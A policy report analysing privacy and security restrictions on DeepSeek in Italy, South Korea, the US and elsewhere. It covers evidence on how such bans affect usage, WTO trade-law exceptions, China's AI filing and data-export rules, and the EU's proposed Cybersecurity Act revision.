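A ban on a whole service blocks a lot of harmless use. A hospital clerk who asks DeepSeek to translate a public leaflet on hand-washing discloses nothing about any patient. The transfer rules don't restrict this, but an order like Italy's blocks it. Opinion 28/2024 could in principle stop the hospital from running V4 Pro on its own servers because of how DeepSeek collected its training data, even though no patient's notes would leave the hospital. The middle reading of the DHS order would remove American-hosted copies that send nothing to China, which makes sense only if the weights themselves are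 dangerous.

The mismatch is clearest for hijacking. The transfer rules would prevent the hospital from sending even one patient's letter to a server in China running GLM-5.2, even though none of the public attacks hijacked that model. They don't prevent the hospital from running R1-0528, which did badly in CAISI's 2025 test, on a server in its own building.

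## Have the restrictions changed who uses Chinese models?

The restrictions mainly apply to DeepSeek's hosted service, so any effect should appear in the use of its app and website. People who run its models elsewhere could continue as before. Nobody appears to have published a proper estimate of the effect on DeepSeek. The best evidence on how a privacy regulator's block affects users comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for a month in 2023.

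### What Italians did without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 1 to 28 April 2023 because of the Garante's order. The block gave economists a natural experiment because it was sudden and neighbouring countries kept access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used timestamped activity records from just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They took the change in Italian programmers' output when the ban began and subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all three countries.

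The study's main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. Normally, about 2.4% of programmers who listed an employer or other organisation did. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison, a drop of about half. It recovered over the next three working days. There was no drop among programmers who listed no organisation, or in broader measures of activity.

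Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, an index of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than a model based on other EU countries predicted. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. The number of Italians connecting to Tor, an anonymity network, through its hidden entry points rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost two days setting up these tools before going back to work.

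The 50% figure needs considerable caution because a later version of the study found different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at whether people did any productive work on a given day. Overall, the ban made no significant difference. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers (those with newer accounts) were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. They may have done better because the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty.

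By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' output by 6.4%, with beginners among those who gained. It compares Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The two studies use different periods and measures, so neither really refutes the other. Together they leave the economic cost of a four-week block very uncertain.

VPNs make the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on output harder to measure. A programmer in Milan who reached ChatGPT through a server in Paris still counts as blocked in the data, which pulls the estimate towards zero. If the ban cut output by 9% for those who obeyed it and a third of users evaded it, a study would find a drop of about 6%. *Beyond Code* shows that searches for "VPN" rose in Italy during the ban and fell back afterwards, but nobody knows how many people used one.

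Research on companies has produced a larger estimate. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. That seems large for the temporary loss of a chatbot that employees could still reach through a VPN, so other news about those firms may explain part of it.

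OpenAI enforced Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban itself, whereas DeepSeek left its website open in Italy, so nobody needed a VPN to use it. By 2025 there were also many more rivals to switch to. The Italian order against DeepSeek therefore probably inconvenienced users less than the ChatGPT ban did and changed their behaviour less.

### South Korea's users left before the suspension

South Korea has the best public figures on DeepSeek's app. The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet* reports them from IGAWorks, a company that estimates app use.

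| | 28 January 2025 | 4 February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, daily users | 191,556 | 74,688 | −61% |
| DeepSeek, new installations | 171,257 | 20,452 | −88% |
| ChatGPT, daily users | 605,574 | 739,957 | +22% |
| ChatGPT, new installations | 30,971 | 26,985 | −13% |

The app had already lost most of its daily users when DeepSeek withdrew it from the Korean stores on 15 February, so the suspension can't have caused that fall. The newspaper blamed warnings by public bodies and companies. Those may have contributed, but the PIPC did not tell the public to be careful until about three days after the second set of figures. Installations also fell 88% within a week, which suggests that most curious people had already tried the app.

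The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* suggests that the suspension then sent people to ChatGPT, whose daily users rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th and 855,979 on the 18th. This is weak evidence because the 16th was a Sunday, and people who use a chatbot for work or study would come back on Monday anyway. ChatGPT had also been growing faster earlier in the month, from 1.8 million weekly users at the end of January to just over 2 million a week later.

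Even the number of people who used DeepSeek at its peak is uncertain. PBS cites an estimate by another firm, Wiseapp Retail, of 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with IGAWorks' peak of 191,556 daily users, because seven days at that level would give 1.34 million users only if nobody opened the app on more than one day. If Wiseapp is right, though, the PIPC's estimate that 1.5 million users' data went abroad is more plausible than its arithmetic made it look.

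There seems to be no public count of how many Koreans returned to DeepSeek when its app became available again on 28 April 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's use in South Korea was minimal in the second half of that year, and attributes this to established rivals that already met people's needs. Microsoft sells a competing chatbot and is a major investor in OpenAI, but the explanation is plausible because OpenAI's models had recently become much better at Korean, and in April 2025 a craze for turning photos into cartoons in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli brought ChatGPT millions of first-time users. ChatGPT had more than 16 million new installations in South Korea that year, according to The Financial News' *The app that beat KakaoTalk and was used by 93% of Koreans* (2026).

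The regulator may still have had some effect, even with the cartoon craze. DeepSeek's app was missing from the Korean stores until 28 April, for much of the period when those new users were choosing a chatbot. Someone who installed ChatGPT in April to make a cartoon had little reason to look for a second app in May.

AI use in South Korea kept growing. The share of working-age people using it rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It rose another 3.5 points in the second quarter, the largest gain of any country, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

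### Italy has a ban but no public figures

DeepSeek was gone from the Italian app stores by 29 January 2025, according to ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025). That was a day after the Garante's first letter and a day before its order. If the regulator reduced DeepSeek use on Italian phones, it probably did so through the letter rather than the order.

The measurement company Comscore tracks DeepSeek's website in Italy, but the figures that would show the restrictions' effect on it don't seem to be public. Sensemakers, which presents Comscore's data there, adds DeepSeek's visitors to those of ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and several other tools. The combined audience averaged 13.7 million people a month in 2025, up from 7.8 million in 2024. DeepSeek could have lost all its Italian visitors without visibly slowing that growth.

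### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's report on 2025 contains the widest comparison of countries. By its estimates, DeepSeek held 89% of the Chinese market, roughly half the market in Belarus (56%) and Cuba (49%), and 43% of Russia's. Use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and it was low in North America and Europe.

Privacy law explains little of this pattern. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and American services restrict access in several of the countries where it does best. Its share tended to be high where it was the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies (ClickOrlando, 2026). Use was also low in the United States, where private users face no ban, so regulators can't be the main reason it was low in Europe.

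Microsoft's numbers would also be a poor tool for detecting the effect of a ban. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company estimates AI use in a country:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The data come mostly from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share usage data. Microsoft identifies visits to AI sites and scales the result up to include phones, using each country's general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. The Italian and Korean measures removed a phone app, so they could cut its use drastically without changing anything Microsoft measures directly.

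In parts of Europe, so many people refuse to send data that Microsoft blends each country's own figure with the world average. Where users send data at half the global rate, the world average makes up half of the estimate. This makes countries look more alike than they are. Misra and colleagues also warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China, which are among the places where DeepSeek seems most popular. The technical paper describes the estimate of overall AI use. The estimate of DeepSeek's share may involve other steps, but it uses data from the same computers.

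The newer Microsoft report, on the first quarter of 2026, does not give DeepSeek's share by country. It puts overall AI use in Italy at 30.2%, up from 27.8% in late 2025, but this again does not measure the use of any single chatbot.

### Novelty wore off in China too

China is a useful check because no regulator there was trying to keep DeepSeek out. Its average monthly downloads there still fell 72%, from about 81 million, between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. The article attributes the drop to complaints about quality and to delays in releasing R2, the expected successor to R1.

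KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's user numbers in China fell by only 9%, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao gained. A fall in downloads therefore greatly overstates how many people stop using an app. Comparing Italian or Korean downloads before and after an order would show a sharp fall, but much of it would have happened without the order.

These figures also make Microsoft's 89% for China look doubtful. Doubao is a large rival, and a measure based on visits from Windows computers could easily miss people who use it on their phones.

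### The weights went on spreading

Records of model use show that Chinese open-weight models were spreading while regulators restricted DeepSeek's hosted service, but they can't isolate the effect of privacy law on the use of those models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads, slightly more than American developers' models. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek made up most of the Chinese share.

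Download counts are a rough guide to use. An automated system may fetch the same files every night, while a cloud company may fetch them once and serve a million customers. Small models are also overrepresented, because few people own a machine that can run a model the size of V4 Pro. The public counts aren't broken down by country, so they can't show whether Italians reacted to the ban by running DeepSeek on their own computers.

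Data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, measures use more closely. *State of AI*, its 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers about 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly traffic rose from roughly 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data, so the Chinese share of all AI use is almost certainly lower.

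OpenRouter's headline share also combines requests that a privacy regulator would treat very differently. When a developer picks a DeepSeek model there, the request may go to DeepSeek in China or to an American company that hosts the same weights.

The most recent figures point to growing interest among US businesses. In June 2026 DeepSeek topped a spending tracker's list of "trending" suppliers, as companies looked for cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic (Shen, 2026, *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI*). The list probably reflects growth better than size, and a supplier can grow quickly from a small base. Payments to DeepSeek would also be for its own hosted service, because a company that rents the same model from an American cloud provider pays that provider.

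That month Microsoft was considering running a DeepSeek model on its own machines to cut the cost of Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products for office work, according to *Microsoft DeepSeek* (Constantin, 2026). A year earlier the company had banned its employees from using DeepSeek, ClickOrlando reports. The plan is consistent with the ban, which concerned a service run from China, because it would keep customers' prompts with Microsoft. If many companies make the same choice, restrictions on the hosted service may shift some use to downloaded weights instead of ending it. So far only a handful of examples suggest such a shift, and Microsoft's motive was cost.

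### A comparison that could settle it

The available figures suggest that fading novelty and better rivals explain most of DeepSeek's decline in South Korea, and probably in Italy too. A better answer would require the method Kreitmeir and Raschky used to study ChatGPT.

A researcher could compare visits to DeepSeek from Italy with visits from France and the Netherlands, whose regulators only asked questions or warned users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that visits fell by 60% in Italy and 50% in the other two countries between late January and May 2025. If Italian visits would also have fallen by 50% without the order, then the order left Italian traffic a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been, at 40 of every 100 original visits instead of 50. Fading novelty and competition from rivals would account for the rest of the decline.

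Some of the data needed to answer this already exist. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank paper, uses estimates of monthly visits to 60 AI tools by country up to May 2025. By these estimates, DeepSeek was among the five most visited tools in April 2025, while ChatGPT still had 77% of all the traffic. The data leave out API use and models that companies run themselves. VPN use would also exaggerate the order's effect, because someone in Rome connecting through Paris would be counted as one fewer visitor from Italy and one more from France.

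Timing is a bigger problem, because DeepSeek became famous on about 20 January and left the Italian app stores by the 29th, leaving only a few days to check whether usage in Italy and France was following the same trend before the removal. Monthly data are too coarse for this, so the researcher would need daily figures, which companies such as Comscore and IGAWorks probably sell. Running the same comparison for Grok, another newcomer to the five most visited tools, would help show whether Italians tired of new chatbots faster than the French did.

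Bad publicity also spreads to other countries. A student in Lyon may have deleted the app after reading about the Italian order. A comparison between Italy and France would miss that and measure only what the order did beyond the effect of the news.

South Korea is a cleaner test because its restriction ended. When DeepSeek's app returned on 28 April 2025, the initial excitement was over and the company had fixed many of the faults. If the suspension had kept out people who wanted the app, installations should have jumped that week compared with a country such as Japan, where no regulator had removed it. If installations hardly rose, most of those people had already lost interest. IGAWorks was counting Korean installations daily in early 2025, so it may well have the figures for that week.

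## What changes when a ban is called privacy rather than security?

The legal basis for banning an app determines who can order the ban and how anyone can challenge it. DeepSeek therefore has reason to care which law is used, as does China as a trading partner, though people who lose the app probably don't.

The legal basis does not always match the reason officials give. In February 2025 Canada's Treasury Board recommended that departments restrict DeepSeek on government devices, citing, according to Christakis and Raj, "serious privacy concerns". That month South Korea's intelligence service objected that DeepSeek collected too much personal data and shared it with advertisers, an objection a privacy regulator might have made.

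| | Privacy order | Security order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator independent of the government | A minister, an agency or the government as employer |
| What the authority must show | A breach of a rule that protects individuals | A risk to the state |
| Reasons | Usually public | Often a public summary with secret evidence |
| Who can appeal | The company, and people who complained | The company, if the law allows it |
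| How the company gets back in | By correcting the breach | By persuading the government that the risk has gone |

Calling a ban privacy rather than security changes who decides. In Belgium, the minister Vanessa Matz barred federal staff from using DeepSeek after a risk assessment by the national cybersecurity centre. A minister can give up such a ban in trade talks, but Chinese diplomats can't get the Italian order lifted that way, because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is independent of the government.

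The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek at all, partly because of the model's "origin". A privacy regulator can't ban a service for its origin. But the Irish High Court put the burden of proof on TikTok, so a Chinese company that transfers data to China is in a weaker position than the table suggests.

A security order can bind agencies before the public can read it. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the US order against Acronis took effect on 11 July 2025, ten weeks before the government published it. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, announced its DeepSeek ban the day it issued it.

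A company can usually contest a privacy or security order in court, but privacy law also lets members of the public ask a regulator to investigate. Homo Digitalis, a Greek civil society group, asked Greece's data protection regulator to investigate DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. The regulator opened a case a week later, which led it to order DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. Members of the public have no comparable right to start a security review, or to complain that one is too harsh.

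No company can change Chinese surveillance law, whether the order that relies on it is based on privacy or security. But some security objections can be resolved technically. India's IT minister, for example, said that DeepSeek's open model could run on Indian servers once it had passed security checks.

### Two exceptions in world trade law

If China challenged a ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whether the ban was called a privacy or a security measure would also affect the legal defence. The relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Members generally may not treat one country's services worse than another's, and in sectors they have opened to trade, they must treat foreign services as well as their own.

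Article XIII of the GATS exempts services that governments buy for their own use, so these rules largely don't apply to bans on government devices. The DHS order therefore probably needs no exception under the GATS. Because the Italian order covers the public, it needs an exception if it breaches those rules.

Article XIV(c)(ii) contains the privacy exception. The EU would have to defend the Italian ban in four steps:

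1. The GDPR protects people's privacy and is itself consistent with the GATS.
2. The ban secures compliance with the GDPR.
3. The ban is necessary for that purpose. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, the ban's contribution to it and the harm to trade, and asks whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.
4. The ban does not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where like conditions prevail, and is not a disguised restriction on trade.

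Necessity would be the hardest step. China could point to South Korea, which obtained more changes from DeepSeek with a pause in downloads than Italy did with a ban. The EU could reply that DeepSeek had told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it, but that reply gets weaker the longer the ban stays in place after DeepSeek has fixed the faults. On discrimination, China would cite the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU would answer that conditions in China and the United States are not alike, because the Commission has examined American law and found it adequate. Some trade lawyers doubt that the EU's transfer rules would pass the necessity test, and no panel appears to have decided the point.

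The security exception, Article XIV *bis*, lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It has no clause on discrimination, and a state may withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to those interests. But the exception applies only to military supply, nuclear materials, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Only the emergency clause could plausibly fit a chatbot, and APEC Currents (2019), summarizing Ferracane's research on limits to data flows, concentrates on that clause.

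### What the 2019 panel held

The phrase "which it considers" raises the question whether a WTO panel can review a state's claim at all. A panel answered that question in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case about goods. The security clause for services has nearly the same wording as the one for goods, so the panel's reasoning probably applies to services too.

Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From 2016 the trucks and trains had to enter from Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction over matters of its security. The United States also argued that panels could not review such claims, while Canada thought a state must at least act in good faith, according to the Canadian Bar Association.

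The panel rejected Russia's argument and divided up the questions:

| Question | Who judges it |
|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, objectively |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The panel, by a low standard |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state |

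The WTO panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Russia won largely because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The panel added that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain the security interest at risk. It also said a state would breach good faith by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests.

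The panel's account of the clause's history is awkward for the United States. In 1947 an American negotiator warned that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun", and the American delegation had voted internally to leave parts of the clause open to review.

In a dispute over DeepSeek, China and the EU would probably each prefer the argument the other made in the Russian case, which would be awkward for both. In that case, China favoured wide discretion for states to define their security interests, and the EU wanted panels to interpret the term.

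The EU would struggle to present a chatbot's privacy faults as an emergency. Tension with China may not qualify either. In December 2022 a WTO panel on origin labels for Hong Kong goods held that the US dispute with China over Hong Kong did not qualify as an emergency. The United States can block such rulings in practice by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019.

The privacy exception is therefore easier to invoke, because no emergency has to exist, but harder to satisfy, because the panel judges necessity for itself. A draft WTO agreement on electronic commerce would change this. *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024), from the American technology industry group CCIA, quotes a clause in the draft that has no necessity test. The clause protects any privacy measure, including limits on data transfers, as long as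 the country's law provides instruments for sending data abroad. The GDPR would probably qualify, because any company can sign its standard contractual clauses, even if hardly any could show that they work for transfers to China. CCIA's members earn money from free data flows, but its worry is reasonable, because a government that wanted to exclude a foreign service would have a good reason to call the ban a privacy measure.

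### The case for using privacy law

The argument that privacy law may properly keep out a foreign AI service has three premises:

1. The harm to users is real.
2. A general law against it already exists.
3. Courts review how regulators apply that law.

Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, argued that Germans are harmed because they lose enforceable rights once their data reach China. Romano traces the problem to China's own privacy law, under which the need to cooperate with the state can override a person's consent. In reply, *Data Protection, or a Smokescreen* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that DeepSeek needs the data to provide its service. That is true of the prompts, but the objection is about who else can obtain them. A better reply is that nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese official read a DeepSeek user's chats. This only slightly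 weakens the case for emergency bans, since any request for the chats could be secret.

The existence of the law is harder to dispute, but how much of the problem it covers is in doubt. Global Relay's *DeepSeek and personal data transfers to China* concludes that current data protection rules don't settle whether Europe and the United States should let a rival power collect their citizens' data by offering them something free. That is largely right under the EDPB's reading of "transfer", which leaves regulators to rely on general duties that lawmakers did not write with foreign intelligence services in mind.

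Court review has worked for companies that used it. Mulcahy cancelled the Irish orders against TikTok, and a Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine. Christakis prefers binding orders to Berlin's notices because companies can challenge orders in court. But DeepSeek does not appear to have challenged the Italian order, so no judge has examined the order's one sentence on storage in China. Companies can also appeal against American security orders, though possibly without seeing all the evidence.

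### The case against

Privacy regulators don't gather intelligence, so they can't find out by themselves whether a Chinese agency uses DeepSeek's data. TikTok made a related complaint in the Irish courts, arguing that the DPC had misjudged Chinese law. South Korea offers the best answer to regulators' lack of intelligence. Its intelligence service warned on 9 February 2025 that DeepSeek could send chat records to servers owned by Chinese companies. Christakis and Raj cite a report that the service named one of the servers, volceapplog.com. An inspection by the PIPC, the country's privacy regulator, then established that prompts had gone to ByteDance's Volcano. The intelligence service also reported that DeepSeek collected typing patterns, which DeepSeek later denied to the PIPC. The PIPC could demand answers about the service's useful leads, but this arrangement depends on an intelligence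 service that is willing to speak publicly.

Another objection is that a test based on data flows misses dangers in the model itself. The Cross-Border Data Forum makes this point, drawing on Christakis's work on running DeepSeek locally. A security rule can cover those dangers. The University of Idaho, applying US Energy Department requirements, banned DeepSeek from department-owned devices in August 2025, and the ban included downloaded weights. But a privacy law is not defective because it leaves out other dangers, so the objection applies only to governments that treat a privacy order as enough.

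The most serious charge is that governments can pursue political aims through a neutral law. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, complained that Western countries target companies such as DeepSeek simply because they are Chinese. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, makes a more careful criticism in *The National Security Internet* (2026). He argues that security rules for digital services reduce competition, invite retaliation and give governments more control over speech, while offering protection that people can easily get round. Chander is criticizing the general turn to security in digital regulation, in China as well as the United States, rather than privacy regulators in particular.

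Italy had blocked two American chatbots before it blocked DeepSeek, which is fairly good evidence against the charge of bias. As Chander (2025) points out in a draft, China pioneered the national firewall. That leaves it poorly placed to complain, but it doesn't make the complaint wrong. The political risk is probably greater in Brussels than in Rome, because the Commission makes the adequacy decisions and has diplomatic interests that a privacy regulator lacks.

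### Keeping the two functions apart

After *Schrems II*, European regulators can't ignore foreign intelligence services altogether. But they can limit themselves to whether individuals have enough protection from those services, and leave threats to the state to other authorities. Several existing proposals and practices would help them do this.

Christakis and Raj want regulators to say precisely which GDPR provisions a company has breached. Regulators could also state what the company must do about each breach. In Italy, this would show whether storage in China is the only reason the ban remains in place.

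Rules can also avoid singling out a company. In February 2025, Hesse's privacy regulator advised caution with AI providers from any country without an adequacy decision, without mentioning DeepSeek. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools on office devices, giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Such rules are harder to attack as discrimination, but they restrict more tools, including the American ones in India's case.

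Faults in the models belong under product rules. Romano expects the Garante would have asked for more safeguards if the EU's AI Act had fully applied in January 2025. The Act would be a better basis than privacy law for dealing with hijacking, but would not remove the worry about prompts sent to China.

Governments should use security law to address the remaining question of what a rival state might learn about a country from its citizens' chats. The Czech cybersecurity agency already works this way. If Italy did the same, the Garante could lift its ban once DeepSeek had met its privacy duties, while a security authority decided openly what ministries and hospitals may use. Private users would then regain access to the app unless parliament voted to block it.

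## Are these rules dividing the AI market into blocs?

Each DeepSeek case concerns one app in one country. The larger claim, usually called fragmentation, is that data and security rules are splitting the market for AI services along political lines, with Chinese services in China and its partner countries and American services in the United States and its allies.

The claim that these rules are dividing the AI market into blocs is hard to prove because it is partly about causes. It is true only if government rules keep out services people would otherwise use, and if those rules follow political loyalties. DeepSeek lost most of its South Korean users before its app left the app stores, so an American lead there is weak evidence about the effect of regulation.

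A rough test is to look at what an ordinary resident can use:

| Country | Main American chatbots | DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Not officially, because the companies exclude it | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Website open despite the ban | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |

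The market has not split into two real blocs, since DeepSeek appears in the lower half of the table. The American bans cover only government work. China is the only country here whose own rules shut out a rival's main chatbots, and the American companies also choose to stay out of China.

### Getting a chatbot approved in China

A company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, impose this requirement. XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, describes the measures as China's first legislation specific to generative AI.

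The duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any general chatbot. The provider needs a security assessment, and the chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". In practice, the chatbot has to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Services must also display their model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. An app that calls a filed model through an API only needs to register with a local office.

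MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 generative AI services filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's figures show another 120 filed by the end of April 2026.

Chinese companies have to file too, and officials pursue them. The founder of the companion chatbot Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The rule is therefore formally neutral, much like the GDPR, but foreign companies must do different things to comply with each. DeepSeek could satisfy much of the Italian order by translating a privacy policy and naming a representative, whereas OpenAI would have to censor ChatGPT for the Communist Party.

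Chinese regulators also have the powers over app stores that Berlin lacked. Chambers reports that the CAC may take down services that haven't filed, and that app stores must check compliance before they list a service. Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect.

The filing rule also affects downloaded models. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers were to build public services only on models that had completed filing. A developer in Shenzhen can download OpenAI's gpt-oss and experiment with it, but would probably struggle to get approval for a public app built on it. European privacy law has no equivalent restriction on a German app built on DeepSeek's weights.

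None of the main American chatbot makers is known to have filed, and they don't want Chinese customers. OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, which is close to the Berlin regulator's argument about DeepSeek.

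Either side's restrictions alone would keep ChatGPT out of China, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to Chinese law. Almost none of it can be due to privacy regulators' actions since 2025.

### China's limits on sending data abroad

China also restricts data going the other way. Under its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, as rules from March 2024 apply it, the procedure depends mainly on how many people's data a company sends abroad in a calendar year:

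| Data sent abroad | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people | Nothing beyond its general duties |
| Ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people | File a standard contract or get a certificate |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | File a standard contract or get a certificate |
| Larger amounts, or "important data" | Pass a CAC security assessment |

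There are exemptions, for instance for booking a hotel abroad, and operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

China's thresholds resemble the US Justice Department's, and its standard contract resembles the European one. Unlike European regulators, the CAC assesses large data exports before they happen, and national security is openly one of its concerns. The law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

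Article 43 of the same law is more relevant to the fragmentation claim because it lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that discriminates against it over the protection of personal information. A European privacy order could therefore, at least in principle, lead to a Chinese one. China does not appear to have used the article over DeepSeek.

### How China answered the American order

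The DHS order against DeepSeek became public on 19 October 2026, and two Chinese ministries responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding understandings between the two presidents. The commerce ministry treated the order as both a breach of a diplomatic truce and a wrong done to one company.

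The commerce ministry also said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of host countries, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). DeepSeek's record in Italy and South Korea is mixed at best, though it later corrected much of what regulators there objected to.

An earlier Chinese reply addressed the privacy argument more directly. In February 2025, after Australia's ban, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This does not answer the European objection that Chinese law makes the government's requests for data legal.

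China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm Chinese interests, but China appears to have taken no countermeasures. That may be because the order did DeepSeek little harm, since federal agencies were not its main customers.

### Europe between the two

Europe has no single position on DeepSeek because national regulators have applied the same regulation differently, from Italy's ban to Luxembourg's advice to be careful. The European Commission's closest attempt at a common rule was in a security law.

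On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. Article 100 of the draft would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns, using criteria that CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* describes as non-technical. One criterion is a lack of legal remedies, which is also a reason to stop a data transfer under the *Schrems* judgments.

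Companies with links to a designated country could then become "high-risk suppliers". According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), they would automatically lose access to EU funding, public procurement and work on technical standards. Customers might also have to remove equipment they had lawfully bought. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that mobile networks would have up to 36 months to remove it from their key assets.

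The drafters were thinking mainly of Huawei's telecoms equipment. In *Five key takeaways*, Taylor Wessing expects the rules to affect that industry most. A Chinese language model would probably have come under the rules only as part of a key system in a covered sector, such as software that runs an electricity grid, so they would not have affected someone chatting with DeepSeek at home.

The proposal shared a weakness with the GDPR, which is that the EU has no general power over its members' national security. The Commission therefore based the draft on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which is about the single market. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether this legal basis was appropriate, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026). An adviser to the Court of Justice had recently concluded, in a separate Estonian case, that each member state decides how to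 protect its own security.

Governments also disagreed about the substance. Sweden wanted European rules because countries had diverged under the existing voluntary approach to 5G, as Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports, while Finland valued the freedom to go further than Brussels. The Dutch justice minister worried about the power to designate entire countries. A study put the first-year cost to Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The Netherlands China Business Council paid for the study, so the upper figure deserves some suspicion.

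China also put pressure on the EU, calling the draft discriminatory at the WTO in June (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). At the end of November, EU governments reportedly dropped the country designations because they feared Chinese retaliation, but kept the power to act against individual suppliers (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis objected that refusing to name hostile countries weakens Europe's influence. The European Parliament still has to agree to the final text.

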